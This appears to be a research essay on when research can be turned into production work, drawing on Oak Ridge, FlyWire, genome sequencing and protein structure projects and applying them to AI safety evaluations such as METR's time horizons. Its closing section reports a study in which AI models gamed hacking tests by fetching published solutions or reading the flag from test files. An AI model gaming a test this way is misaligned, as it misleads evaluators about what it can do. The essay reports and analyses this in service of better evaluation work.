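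Bob Ellingson, a Tennessee Eastman employee, learned to run a calutron at Berkeley in the summer of 1943 and then taught operators until he moved into the plant in January 1944, so his classes could have lasted a few months at most. Y-12's *Bob Ellingson remembers* describes how he explained the machine's currents in terms of money. Some recruits found the place so alarming that they left within a day.

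Engineers also simplified the job by altering the meters. The correct readings would otherwise have changed as the uranium fed into the machines became more enriched, but with the altered meters, operators could always aim for the same number. George Banic, who worked on the calutrons for years, said the operators did not know the real purity of the material and "didn't need to know". Like Blanch's coloured pencils, the altered meters left workers with one less concept to learn. Before long one operator could look after up to four machines.

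Lawrence's own team of experts ran each new unit until they learned how it behaved, and only then handed it over. Engineers remained responsible for the technical side, and supervisors dealt with problems.

Managers told the operators nothing about uranium. The usual cover story was that they were making a catalyst for aircraft fuel. Blanch similarly removed the units and physical descriptions from the secret calculations she prepared during the war, so that nobody could guess the problem. Both workforces did good work without knowing what it was for. This was impressive routinizing, but workers who didn't know the research question couldn't learn how to choose a better one.

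### Did the operators really beat the scientists?

Many accounts of Oak Ridge include a contest in which the young women who worked as operators outproduced a team of scientists. The best source is Nichols's recollection, which appears in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025). Nichols recalled telling Lawrence that the operators were outproducing Lawrence's PhDs, which the two men confirmed by checking the figures. Lawrence said his people were not trying, Nichols told him to make them try, and the women won the contest that followed.

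Other versions differ. In the Y-12 column about Ellingson, Tennessee Eastman sets up the contest after scientists at Berkeley question its hiring, and each side gets the same number of machines. The column gives no source for this account. In the Tennessee Encyclopedia, the women beat a team at Berkeley. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer at Oak Ridge, does not mention a contest in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* (2007). He remembers that a PhD would sometimes try to improve a machine's settings and make them worse, and the operator would have to correct them.

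Some sort of contest probably took place, since Nichols says he arranged it. But he was recalling it later and had a stake in the result, and neither he nor the Y-12 column gives a date, duration or production figure. The comparison that started the argument may also have been unfair. If Lawrence's team was breaking in new units while the operators ran units that already worked, the operators would have produced more even if both groups were equally good.

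The usual explanation for the result is that the two groups handled the controls differently. Nichols said that the scientists "could not refrain from time-consuming investigation" of small movements on the dials. According to the Y-12 column, the women left the controls alone until a meter reached an upper or lower limit, while the scientists kept adjusting them to get the highest reading.

A simple model shows why constant adjustment can do harm. Suppose each reading differs from the target by a random amount e, with variance σ², and the amounts are independent. An operator who leaves the knob alone gets readings with variance σ². An operator who corrects the full error every time carries the last random error into the next setting, with its sign reversed. The next reading is then off by

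eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

which has variance 2σ². The readings scatter about 41% more widely because of the corrections. Real machines also drift, so somebody has to correct them eventually, and a limit on the meter tells the operator when.

Rockwell explains the women's success differently. He compares them to a country boy who knows no engineering but can tune an old car by touch. On this view, they were using tacit knowledge from months at the controls as well as following a rule. Both explanations could be partly true. Either way, the scientists' curiosity was a fault only because the machines already worked. Lawrence's team needed the same curiosity to get a new unit running.

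### Correcting a computer's map of a fly brain

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton, published a map of every neuron in the brain of an adult fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections between them.

Researchers had cut the brain into thousands of very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software then traced each neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes split one neuron into pieces or joined two together. Proofreaders looked at the traced shapes in three dimensions, found places where a branch stopped abruptly or led into another cell, and reconnected or separated the pieces.

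The proofreading took about 33 person-years, or 66,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. This is a little under half an hour per neuron. The proofreaders included scientists and students from many laboratories, paid tracers, and volunteers who had practised on Eyewire, an online neuron-tracing game. New users could practise on a separate copy of the data.

The system recorded every edit, so anyone who disagreed with a change could find it and reverse it. The two sides of the fly's brain could also be checked against each other, since most types of neuron occur on both. If a neuron on the left has a branch that its partner on the right lacks, a proofreader may have missed something. Researchers also compared the map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain. Biologists did most of the work of sorting neurons into types and explaining what the circuits do. Schlegel and colleagues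 (2024) identified more than 8,400 types, over half of them new.

FlyWire differed from the earlier projects because many of its proofreaders wanted to use the result. A laboratory studying a particular circuit could correct the neurons in it, so a student making the corrections knew what they were for. Everyone else could then use the corrected versions.

Bigger brains need another approach. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. Correcting them at half an hour each would take 17,500 person-years, and the actual time would be longer because mouse neurons are larger. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, but people had thoroughly proofread only a small minority of its neurons. Celii and colleagues (2025) describe a program, NEURD, that does some of the proofreading by looking for shapes that real neurons do not have, such as a branch that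 doubles back sharply. People had to correct a great many neurons by hand before anyone could write such rules with much confidence.

### Yeast without a factory

The yeast genome raises a doubt about routinizing research into production work, because scientists sequenced much of it without a factory-style operation. From 1989 the European Commission paid a network of mostly small academic laboratories to sequence it a piece at a time. This network produced over half of the sequence, and a few large centres, including the ones at Hinxton and St. Louis, did other parts. Goffeau and colleagues (1996), in *Life with 6000 Genes*, count some 600 scientists who took part. The complete sequence of about 12 million bases was ready in 1996, years before the human one.

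The laboratories had a reason to do the work well because they studied yeast, though James Watson, like Eric Lander, dismissed projects organized like this as a "cottage industry". In *The Sequences and the Sequencers*, Leng, Viry and colleagues (2022) traced almost 13.5 million submissions of yeast, human and pig DNA to a public database, and some 30,000 publications that first described the sequences. They found that the institutions prominent in sequencing the yeast and pig genomes often balanced submitting sequences and publishing on them more evenly than those that sequenced the human genome. The European yeast laboratories could also withhold their data for a time, which gave them a chance to use it first.

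In the large centres, by contrast, production and use happened in different places and at different times, and people thought of them as separate. Leng and colleagues argue that historians have treated this arrangement as typical of the whole field when it was only one way to work.

A field can produce an accurate, complete genome without employing hundreds of people who each do one step, but it still needs some central organization. In the yeast network, laboratories worked separately to a common specification. Coordinators divided the DNA among them to avoid duplicated work, and a data centre in Germany assembled the pieces and checked for disagreements where they overlapped.

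The yeast project's approach could not easily be scaled up. The human genome is about 250 times as long as yeast's, so sequencing it in the same seven years at the same output per person would have taken 250 × 600 = 150,000 scientists. That figure is too high, since many of the 600 worked on yeast sequencing only part of the time and the methods were improving. But even a tenth as many scientists would have been far more than anybody had, and most of them would have been sequencing DNA unrelated to their research. The factories were necessary because of the volume, and because so few people had a personal interest in any given piece of the human sequence.

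Students in the network still needed supervisors, so the arrangement does not get around a shortage of mentors. It is attractive to a field with that shortage because a student who sequenced a gene in a yeast laboratory could go on to study what the gene did, with a supervisor who wanted to know.

### Protein structures by the thousand

Through the Protein Structure Initiative, the US National Institutes of Health paid large centres from 2000 to 2015 to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The centres produced many, but biologists disagreed for most of that time about whether the shapes were worth the money.

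A protein is a folded chain of small molecules, and its shape helps explain what it does. To find the shape, scientists usually had to make the protein in bacteria, purify it, crystallise it and fire X-rays at the crystals. Any of these steps could fail, and a student in an ordinary laboratory might spend years on one protein. The centres put thousands of proteins through the same steps, with robots doing much of the handling, and dropped most of those that failed at a step. Their staff were more highly trained than Blanch's clerks or the Oak Ridge operators, so the initiative mainly tests what happens when a field produces results in volume.

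The output was a structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and there were good checks on its accuracy. Crystallographers set aside a small share of the X-ray measurements before fitting a model, then test whether the model predicts them. A model that fits only the data used to build it is probably wrong somewhere.

The first five years cost about $270 million and produced just over 1,100 structures, or roughly $245,000 each, including the cost of developing the pipeline. All three phases together cost close to $900 million and produced several thousand structures.

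Chandonia and Brenner (2006) compared the centres with traditional laboratories in *The Impact of Structural Genomics*. In the year to January 2005, such centres worldwide solved about half of the structures that were the first for their protein family. The most efficient American centre could solve a structure for a quarter of the estimated cost in a traditional laboratory. But the best traditional laboratories were about as efficient, even though they worked on very hard proteins. Other scientists also cited their papers significantly more often.

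In 2007, two well-known structural biologists called for an end to the programme, Gregory Petsko in *An idea whose time has gone* and Peter Moore in *Let's call the whole thing off*. They mainly objected that the centres spent a great deal of money on proteins few biologists were asking about, while individual researchers with specific questions struggled for grants. A centre that must deliver a certain number of structures also has a reason to prefer proteins that crystallize easily. The genome centres had less freedom to choose easy work, because the gaps stayed visible when they postponed the hard parts of a chromosome.

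Defenders replied that the centres deliberately chose proteins unlike any already in the archive. Related proteins have similar shapes, so one new structure lets scientists build rough models of many relatives. Ordinary laboratories also adopted the centres' robots and methods. Citations to a structure's paper would mostly not reflect these benefits, so Chandonia and Brenner's comparison probably undervalues the centres somewhat.

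In the third phase, from 2010, the institute paired the centres with biologists who had particular problems to solve. This was a reasonable response to the critics, and in effect admitted that they had a point about who should choose the proteins. In 2013 the institute decided not to continue the programme, which ended two years later.

The defence looks better now than it did then. AlphaFold, the AI system that in 2020 predicted many protein shapes almost as accurately as experiments could, was trained on structures in the Protein Data Bank. The initiative supplied only a few percent of these structures but chose them for variety, which is useful in training data. How much worse AlphaFold would have been without them is hard to say. Nobody justified the spending this way in 2000, so the critics could hardly have considered it.

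### The six cases compared

| Case | Specified output | Who did most of the work | Main check | What experts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Tables Project | Tables to a set number of decimal places | Up to 450 clerks, most of whom only added | Differences between entries, comparison with other tables | Methods, worksheets, starting values |
| Bubble chamber film | Measured events of chosen kinds | Scanners working from written criteria | Conservation of energy and momentum, second scans | Criteria, software, interpretation |
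| Oak Ridge | Enriched uranium | About 10,000 young women, after a few months' training at most | Meter readings and the amount produced | Starting new units, repairs |
| Fly brain | Correctly traced neurons | Scientists, students, paid tracers and volunteers | Logged edits, comparison of left and right sides | Most cell types, interpretation |
| Yeast genome | Finished sequence | Some 600 scientists, over half the sequence from small laboratories | Overlaps between pieces | Nearly everything |
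| Protein Structure Initiative | Structures in a public archive | Specialist staff and robots | Prediction of data set aside | Choice of proteins, difficult structures |

Experts in the first four cases did much of their work before the newcomers arrived. Blanch found the formulas, Alvarez planned the measuring system before he had the film, Lawrence's team broke in the machines, and the fly researchers had software that already traced most of each neuron correctly. The experts had to stay involved afterward to handle whatever the worksheet or the meter did not cover.

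The better checks, such as subtracting neighbouring entries or adding up momentum, did not involve repeating the work, and only a few needed much expert time.

As with the genome centres, there is little evidence about workers' later careers. The adders, scanners and operators produced a great deal, but there are few signs that many became researchers. The yeast network and the part of FlyWire in which laboratories corrected neurons for their own studies probably taught people more about research, but both relied on people who already had a scientist to work with.

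## What a task needs before it can be routinized

In 1988 a committee of biologists considered whether the United States should pay to sequence the human genome. Its report, the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome*, described working out a sequence as "ideally an exercise of production, not of research", but advised against opening any large sequencing centres yet. Sequencing might eventually suit production, but nobody could do it that way at the time.

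The genome centres and the other large projects suggest six conditions that a task should meet before anyone builds a pipeline for it.

1. An agreed output. The people who will use the output can write down in advance what counts as acceptable, and two competent people who apply this specification to the same item nearly always reach the same verdict.
2. A method that already works. Experts who follow a known procedure get an acceptable result most of the time, and know roughly how often they fail.
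3. Separable steps. A worker can do each step using written instructions and the output of the step before, without knowing what the previous worker was thinking.
4. A cheap check. Inspecting the items and sorting out the failures takes less expert time than supervising the work would, or i + rd < s in the earlier notation.
5. Local errors. A mistake that gets past the check spoils one item and leaves the others about as useful as before.
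6. Value that rises with volume. The thousandth item is still worth more to its users than it costs to make.

Errors in individual items matter more when the result depends on every item being right. Suppose each item independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. A catalogue of 100 items will still be about 99% right, but an argument that needs all 100 to be right has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of holding.

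The table applies the conditions to sequencing at two dates, to a harder biological task, and to an imaginary factory whose managers have orders to produce "understanding of a disease".

| Condition | Sequencing, 1985 | Sequencing, 1995 | Finding what a gene does | Understanding a disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed output | Yes, apart from accuracy | Nearly, with a formal standard in 1996 | Partly | No |
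| Working method | For viruses | Yes, with less practice on human DNA | For some genes | No |
| Separable steps | Yes, but few had tried | Yes, apart from finishing | Some | Few |
| Cheap check | No | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Local errors | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Value rises with volume | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |

### Sequencing before and after

By 1985 experts had a sequencing method that worked on small genomes. In *Historical Sketch*, Sinsheimer (1989) lists a virus of 5,400 bases that Sanger finished sequencing in 1977, another of 49,000, and a third of 125,000 whose sequencing was well under way. The human genome is 24,000 times as long as the third.

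The bigger obstacle was supervision. The National Research Council committee reported that the whole process, from preparing the DNA to reading the gels, needed careful oversight, and that most people thought a laboratory should have at most three technicians per doctoral scientist. In the growth formula, that is a mentor bottleneck with s equal to three. If the 30,000 person-years that the job then seemed to require included the scientists' time, they would have had to supply 7,500 of them.

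Biologists also had not settled how accurate a sequence should be. The committee thought one error in 1,000 bases was tolerable, while the later standard was one in 10,000. At the committee's rate, one in five of the stretches of DNA that code for parts of proteins would have contained an error, because they average about 200 bases. Critics also doubted that more sequence was worth having, because at most 5% of the genome seemed to code for proteins. The committee replied that a complete sequence would serve as a "dictionary" for biologists, even if they did not know what most of the genes did.

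Ten years later, the laboratories at Hinxton and St. Louis had separated the steps, and worm biologists were using even their unfinished data. *The End of the Beginning*, a 1996 editorial signed by Boguski, Chakravarti, Gibbs and two others, noted that the main groups' strategies now differed only subtly, but warned that nobody had an objective measure of quality. Without one, centres that relaxed their standards might produce vast amounts of poor data and perhaps not even save money.

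The two leading centres began production before they had a good, cheap check. Skilled finishers checked the sequence by eye, which was expensive, until phred automated much of the work. A field can apparently start with one condition unmet if experts can make up for it and somebody is working on a replacement. Starting without a working method would be much riskier, because the experts would have nothing to fall back on.

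### What does a gene do?

In the 1980s it could take a laboratory years just to isolate a gene. Geneticists "walked" along a chromosome, using the end of one cloned piece of DNA to find the next. Ten people could not do this ten times as fast, because nobody could start on a piece until someone had found the one before it.

Sulston got the idea for the worm map while listening to a talk on fruit flies, when he realized that he could map all the clones at once. With the map, biologists could look up a gene's position and get the clone from a freezer. John White, a colleague of Sulston's, remembered that laboratory meetings had become "absolutely mind-numbing" because people talked only about their progress in finding genes and forgot the biology. Routinizing the search let them return to the biology.

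Finding out what a gene does remained research. One biologist may want to know which chemical reaction its protein helps along, while another wants to know what goes wrong in an animal that lacks the gene, and both could give correct answers that look nothing alike. A common method is to break the gene and see what happens, but this reveals little if the animal dies as an embryo or a second gene does the same job. Biologists also often guess a gene's function from its resemblance to a gene they already know, so a wrong answer about one gene can spread to its relatives.

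One slow part of the task could go into a pipeline, though much of the task could not. The same is probably true of a lot of research.

### A factory for understanding

The imaginary factory's managers would need a measure of progress to report each week. They might count papers, or genes statistically linked to the disease. The staff would meet either target without necessarily understanding anything. One good explanation is worth more than fifty that contradict each other, but only someone who already knows the disease well can tell which explanation is good. Checking the work would therefore take as much expert time as supervising it.

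In 1995 Mike Stratton's group at the Institute of Cancer Research, near London, was looking for a gene that raises the risk of breast cancer, and had narrowed the search to about a million bases. According to Sulston, the sequencing centres at Hinxton and St. Louis sequenced the region and released the result that November. Within two weeks Stratton's group had confirmed one suspected mutation and found five more, which left no doubt that it had identified the gene, now called BRCA2. The sequencing staff didn't need a theory of cancer, because Stratton's group had one and knew which region to have sequenced.

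### Waiting for a better machine

In 1988, the National Research Council committee considered whether the government should build large centres at once, pay for better methods and pilot projects, or make no special effort. It chose better methods and pilots, and wanted each project to aim for a five- to tenfold improvement in some part of the work. This seems to have been right, because a centre that opened in 1988 would have had to train hundreds of people to read film by eye just before fluorescent machines made that skill useless.

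Généthon, a French laboratory, scaled up too early. It had plenty of automation, but its cloning method did not yet work reliably on human DNA. Daniel Cohen launched the laboratory in 1990, with money from a muscular dystrophy charity, as one of the first automated genome factories. His team cloned human DNA in yeast, in pieces of up to a million bases, and soon had a physical map of the whole genome. But human DNA tended to break up and rearrange itself in yeast, and the very long pieces made this worse. Sulston says the physical map turned out not to be very useful. Cohen's colleague Jean Weissenbach meanwhile produced a different kind of map, which tracked how markers pass through families. He finished it three years ahead of schedule, and the genome project relied on it throughout.

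By late 1994 sequencing worked, and the argument was about price and speed. Under an official plan for 1998, published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, all the large centres together would reach 100 million finished bases a year. Under Waterston's plan for a fast draft, two centres would each produce twice that, at slightly lower accuracy.

The plan's reviewers mostly wanted to wait. American reviewers said a better method might arrive within three years, and Waterston got a quarter of the money he had requested for the first year. Mike Dexter, who led the British review, later said that spending heavily in the mid-1990s would have meant buying "old-fashioned machines" and expensive chemicals. Waterston and Sulston intended to automate as they went, but Eric Lander thought they were "out of their minds" to scale up before automating more of the process.

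Dexter had a point. Sulston's own figures have the price falling from 75 cents a base to 15 cents over five years, or about 28% a year. Three billion bases would have cost $2.25 billion at the starting price and about $620 million less a year later.

But nobody was going to buy the whole genome in the first year. If the centres had started at once and doubled their output every year for five years, they would have made more than half the bases in the fifth year, when the price was about 21 cents, and paid an average of 29 cents a base. Waiting and making everything in the fifth year would have saved about 8 cents a base, or $250 million, but no centre could have grown that fast. One that waited would still have had to spend years building up.

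The calculation also assumes that prices would have fallen just as fast if everyone had waited, although much of the saving came from people improving the method as they used it. According to NHGRI, the US genome institute, the cost of sequencing a base fell by a steady percentage each year, from about $10 in 1990 to 9 cents in 2002. (Its 1990 figure is well above the one to two dollars that the 1988 committee reported, so they were evidently counting different things.) New machines did help. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that in 2000 Waterston attributed the project's faster pace to better sequencing machines and to Celera.

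The delay gave Celera an opening, because the public project had sequenced only about 10% of the genome when the company announced its plans in 1998. Two years earlier, Boguski and colleagues had judged delay more dangerous than using existing methods. Olson and Green, in *A “Quality-First” Credo for the Human Genome Project*, found the case for large-scale sequencing compelling but still saw "sobering uncertainties" about its cost, how fast capacity could grow, and how much quality would suffer.

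On balance, the committee was right to wait in 1988, but the funders were too cautious in 1995. By then experts had a method that worked, and people could improve it faster by running it than by waiting for something better.

### An argument with five premises

The case for production work in AI safety has five premises:

1. The time of people who can supervise limits how much useful work the field does.
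2. People can write specifications for much of the valuable work.
3. Someone can check the output cheaply.
4. More of this output would lower the risk from AI.
5. Designing the pipeline is worth the expert time it takes.

All five premises have to be true of the same work, so it makes sense to judge particular tasks rather than the whole field. The argument fails if one kind of work is easy to check and a different kind lowers risk. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

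### Do supervisors set the limit?

Employers told MATS that they lacked people who could supervise, which supports the premise that research has a mentor bottleneck. But MATS also found that the big AI companies have two separate kinds of technical safety job. Researchers test new ideas, and implementation staff build the successful ones into the company's products. Implementation is difficult because an engineer who makes a model less likely to give harmful answers must not make it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

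MATS reports that nobody can study this work outside the companies, and that it requires senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to acquire. The companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff. If safety depends mainly on these engineers, an outside organization could routinize a great deal of research and still change little. The findings would have to wait for the same few engineers, just as extra sequencing machines didn't help a centre that had too few finishers.

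For now, the premise looks reasonable for research and testing, but weak for the work closest to the product. Implementation staff need to know whether a change has made the model worse in some other way, and people can build and run tests for that without being able to make the change themselves. Employers suggested letting trainees practise on large shared codebases, which might eventually produce more implementation engineers.

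### A field without a framework

Many people in AI safety call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists in a mature field spend most of their time on what he called normal science. They share a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and model solutions from which they learn which puzzles are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue about the basics, and researchers gather facts almost at random because nobody knows which ones matter.

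Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* describes AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, as pre-paradigmatic. This means that researchers have no paradigm, or generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail applies the term especially to its own research area, agent foundations, which is the theory of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth writes that he had hoped for years that the field would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster, but by December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead".

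If they are right, anyone who writes a specification now is likely to build the assumptions of one school of thought into it. Hundreds of people could then spend years measuring something that later researchers consider irrelevant.

One reply is that people can agree on an output while disagreeing about theory. Sulston had no hypothesis when he mapped the worm genome, an approach he says some people call "ignorance-driven". Biologists with different ideas about how worms develop used the map. Dovetail also thinks people in AI safety broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need explaining, even if they disagree on how to explain them.

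This reply is only partly convincing. Sulston's colleagues disagreed about development, but they all accepted that genes are made of DNA and that finding them would help. Nobody in AI safety has identified a unit that everyone in the field needs as biologists needed genes. Still, some outputs would be useful to almost any school of thought. A careful record of how a model behaved in 10,000 situations is useful even to people who disagree about why it behaved that way, while a count of the model's "goals" is useful only to those who accept the definition of a goal. The lack of a framework is therefore a reason to specify plain observations first and theoretical quantities later.

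### What Carlsmith thinks people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement, such as how often a model cheats on a task, has improved. In normal science, a term Carlsmith uses more loosely than Kuhn, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

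The division depends on how people can test an idea, not on how clever it is. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, such as training a model to have a hidden goal and seeing whether auditors can find it. Researchers can inspect and alter a model far more freely than neuroscientists can inspect and alter a brain, and they can repeat experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual alignment research, which includes describing new ways AI could go wrong and deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. People have a poor record of settling questions like these.

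Carlsmith mainly asks whether experts can evaluate research at all, but production work needs checks that are quicker and require less training. A good scientist can evaluate an experiment, but it may take a day. An inspector with little training can usually check only the "number-go-up" part, meaning whether a metric improved. So even if Carlsmith is right that experts can evaluate empirical research, only a small part of it may be ready for production.

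A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* raised a deeper problem with an example from biology. Nerve cells release chemicals into the gaps between them and later reabsorb them. The commenter found two figures for how long reabsorption takes, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Both results can be replicated, so both experiments would pass an inspection. The commenter thought one of them rested on a false assumption about what it was measuring. It had apparently timed how long the chemical took to clear from the gap, which can happen before the cells reabsorb it.

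Carlsmith replied that an experiment can test this once someone has suggested it. The commenter answered that this helps only if somebody does suggest it. If a reviewer points out a missing idea, others can check whether it is really missing, but they can't easily check a reviewer's claim that nothing is missing.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute have a related worry about handing alignment research to AI agents. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that the research contains many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if they weren't trying to deceive anybody. Human staff could produce one in the same way.

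Experts would have to recheck a small sample of results, as they did in the genome project, and also examine the specification before production starts and again whenever the models change enough that an old test might no longer measure the same thing. Rechecking a sample worked for the genome project because most sequencing errors were local, so a wrong letter in one clone gave no reason to distrust the letters in the others. But if a test measures the wrong thing, every result from it is wrong in the same way, and rechecking individual results will not reveal this. With both checks, the premise is plausible for number-go-up work, but it remains doubtful for the rest.

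### Looking where the light is

*The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth complains that AI safety researchers likewise choose problems because they are easy to work on.

Production work could make this worse. Managers need outputs they can count, and staff whose bosses judge them by volume will tend to pick the easy items. An organization with a hundred people and a pipeline also has a strong reason to believe that the pipeline's output is important. Critics of the Protein Structure Initiative thought its centres were solving structures few biologists had asked for.

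AI safety also has no equivalent of the complete genome. Sequencers had a finite list of about three billion bases, and each new base brought them closer to finishing. There is no such list of tests or experiments for AI models. A thousand more tests might cover new dangers or just measure a familiar one repeatedly, and results for one model may not hold for its successor.

Carlsmith, however, argues that extensive empirical work could help with the problems that are hard to see. Researchers could use it to find out which methods of supervising AI systems work, then apply those methods to conceptual research. Experiments can also turn up evidence of danger, which might persuade companies and governments to slow down. These benefits depend on someone choosing experiments for these purposes and on someone else acting on the results.

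A simple precaution before building a pipeline is to ask who would decide something differently because of its output. Stratton's group could have answered that question about its million bases. If nobody can name a person and a decision, more output probably won't lower the risk much. This premise seems the weakest of the five as a general claim, though it could well be true of particular tasks.

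### What a pipeline costs its designers

Let D be the expert time it takes to design a pipeline. Each item then saves s − i − rd of expert time compared with supervision, so the design pays for itself after

N = D / (s − i − rd)

items. With the earlier made-up figures, inspection saves 43 minutes an item. If two experts spend a year on the design, at 1,800 hours each, D is 216,000 minutes and the pipeline has to make about 5,000 items before it has saved any expert time.

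Rapid AI development makes it harder for a pipeline to break even. The pipeline must make about 48 items a week if its method stays useful for two years, but about 190 if new models make the method obsolete in six months. The genome centres could keep improving one pipeline for a decade because human DNA stayed the same.

The designers can improve their chances by building parts that will still be useful when methods change, such as software that runs tests and records the results. Engineers who are not research mentors can do much of the development work, which lowers D. But a university is a bad place to do this, because doctoral students have to produce original papers, and few examiners would accept a thesis about making someone else's procedure more reliable.

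In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Adam Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and colleagues proposed an alternative called the focused research organization. This is a non-profit created to produce one research tool or dataset, usually over about five years. It runs like a start-up, with full-time scientists and engineers, a chief executive and fixed milestones. It suits projects that are too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough to attract investors. Marblestone and Gamick's non-profit, Convergent Research, helps start such organizations. One of them, E11 Bio, develops cheaper ways of mapping brains, and another maintains Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

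Such an organization is attractive to a field short of mentors because it can hire experienced engineers and managers from other industries, who need a few experts to tell them what to build but not years of research training. It also has an end date, after which its experts can go back to teaching. Its founders must state at the start what they will deliver, so funders can see whether the founders have an agreed output and a working method before paying for a large staff.

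A focused research organization also needs a founder who understands both the research and the engineering, and Kidd thinks founders are one of the things AI safety lacks most. Milestones that made sense at the start can also become a burden. Five years is a reasonable time to build a tool for mapping brains, but a team that promised in 2021 to deliver a particular set of tests for language models by 2026 would have been designing them before ChatGPT existed. In AI safety, it would probably be safer to plan for one or two years and set a date for the funders to decide whether the output is still worth making.

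## Building and running AI safety evaluations as production work

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. AI companies run many before they release a model, and government institutes and non-profits run more. Running evaluations is probably the part of AI safety most like sequencing, because testers repeat the same steps for each new model and can often check the result of a step without having watched it.

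METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, has described in unusual detail how it measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Getting from the original worry to a conclusion takes nine steps: choosing the risk, specifying the tasks, building environments, collecting human attempts, eliciting the model's capabilities, running the tests, grading, checking quality and interpreting the result.

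### How METR gets from a worry to a number

The worry is that AI systems could take over AI research and then improve faster than people can keep them safe. Nobody can test a model for that directly, so researchers needed something related that they could measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Coming up with this measure took research taste, and no manual would have suggested it.

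The first version used 170 tasks. According to *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, 97 came from HCAST and 66 were tiny single-step tasks. The other seven were research engineering problems. HCAST is a collection of software tasks that take engineers between about a minute and 30 hours. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks. For each task, somebody writes instructions and a scoring rule, and an engineer builds an environment. The environment is usually a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside.

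To measure how long people take, METR then collected more than 800 timed attempts for the original set, totalling 2,529 hours. The single-step tasks take very little time, so nearly all those hours went on the other 104 tasks, at about 24 hours each. The people who made the attempts were skilled but didn't need training in AI safety. A field short of mentors can pay for this kind of labour, as the genome centres paid people to prepare templates.

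The times are less reliable than a count of bases, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and only about half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's paid task writers objects that people could drop a task that was going badly and mostly had to stop after eight hours. If four people would need 4, 6, 10 and 12 hours, the last two would run out of time. The geometric mean of the first two times is 4.9 hours, while that of all four would be 7.3, so the task looks a third shorter than it is.

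No attempt at the writer's own task succeeded, so METR relied mainly on the hours a playtester reported. The writer had recruited the playtester, and both earned more if the number was higher. The writer says both were honest, but a sequencing manager would not have tied their pay to the reported hours.

The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Engineers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in software that runs its commands and returns the results, then adjust the instructions and tools until it works well. A broken tool can make a capable model look weak. Even a hundred failures don't prove that a model can't do a task, because somebody may later find instructions that let it succeed. In genome sequencing, a finisher could stop once a clone met the error standard, but nobody has written a comparable standard for when elicitation is complete.

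Running the tests needs little attention, and for most software tasks a program does the grading. METR then fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In a simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k controls how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but reaches 98% only on tasks of about 20 minutes. Some work is worth handing to a machine only at 98% or better, so a 16-hour horizon certainly doesn't mean that people can hand the model two days of work and forget about it.

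A technician with the data could produce the number, but it takes someone else to notice what it leaves out. Transformer's article cites METR's own finding that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks, which are the most like real work.

### Passing a test without solving it

Grading by program seems like the ideal way to check results with little effort. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of data called the flag. A program can instantly compare the model's answer with the right one.

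In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how far to trust such scores. The study, published by the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes they cheated, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution or reading the flag from the testing software's files. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in only 0.3% of the logs for a well-known set of hacking tests.

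Telling the models not to cheat helped, but not enough. The harshest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, and some instructions made four of the models cheat more. The grading program worked correctly throughout, but it checked whether the model had the flag, while the people using the score wanted to know whether the model could hack.

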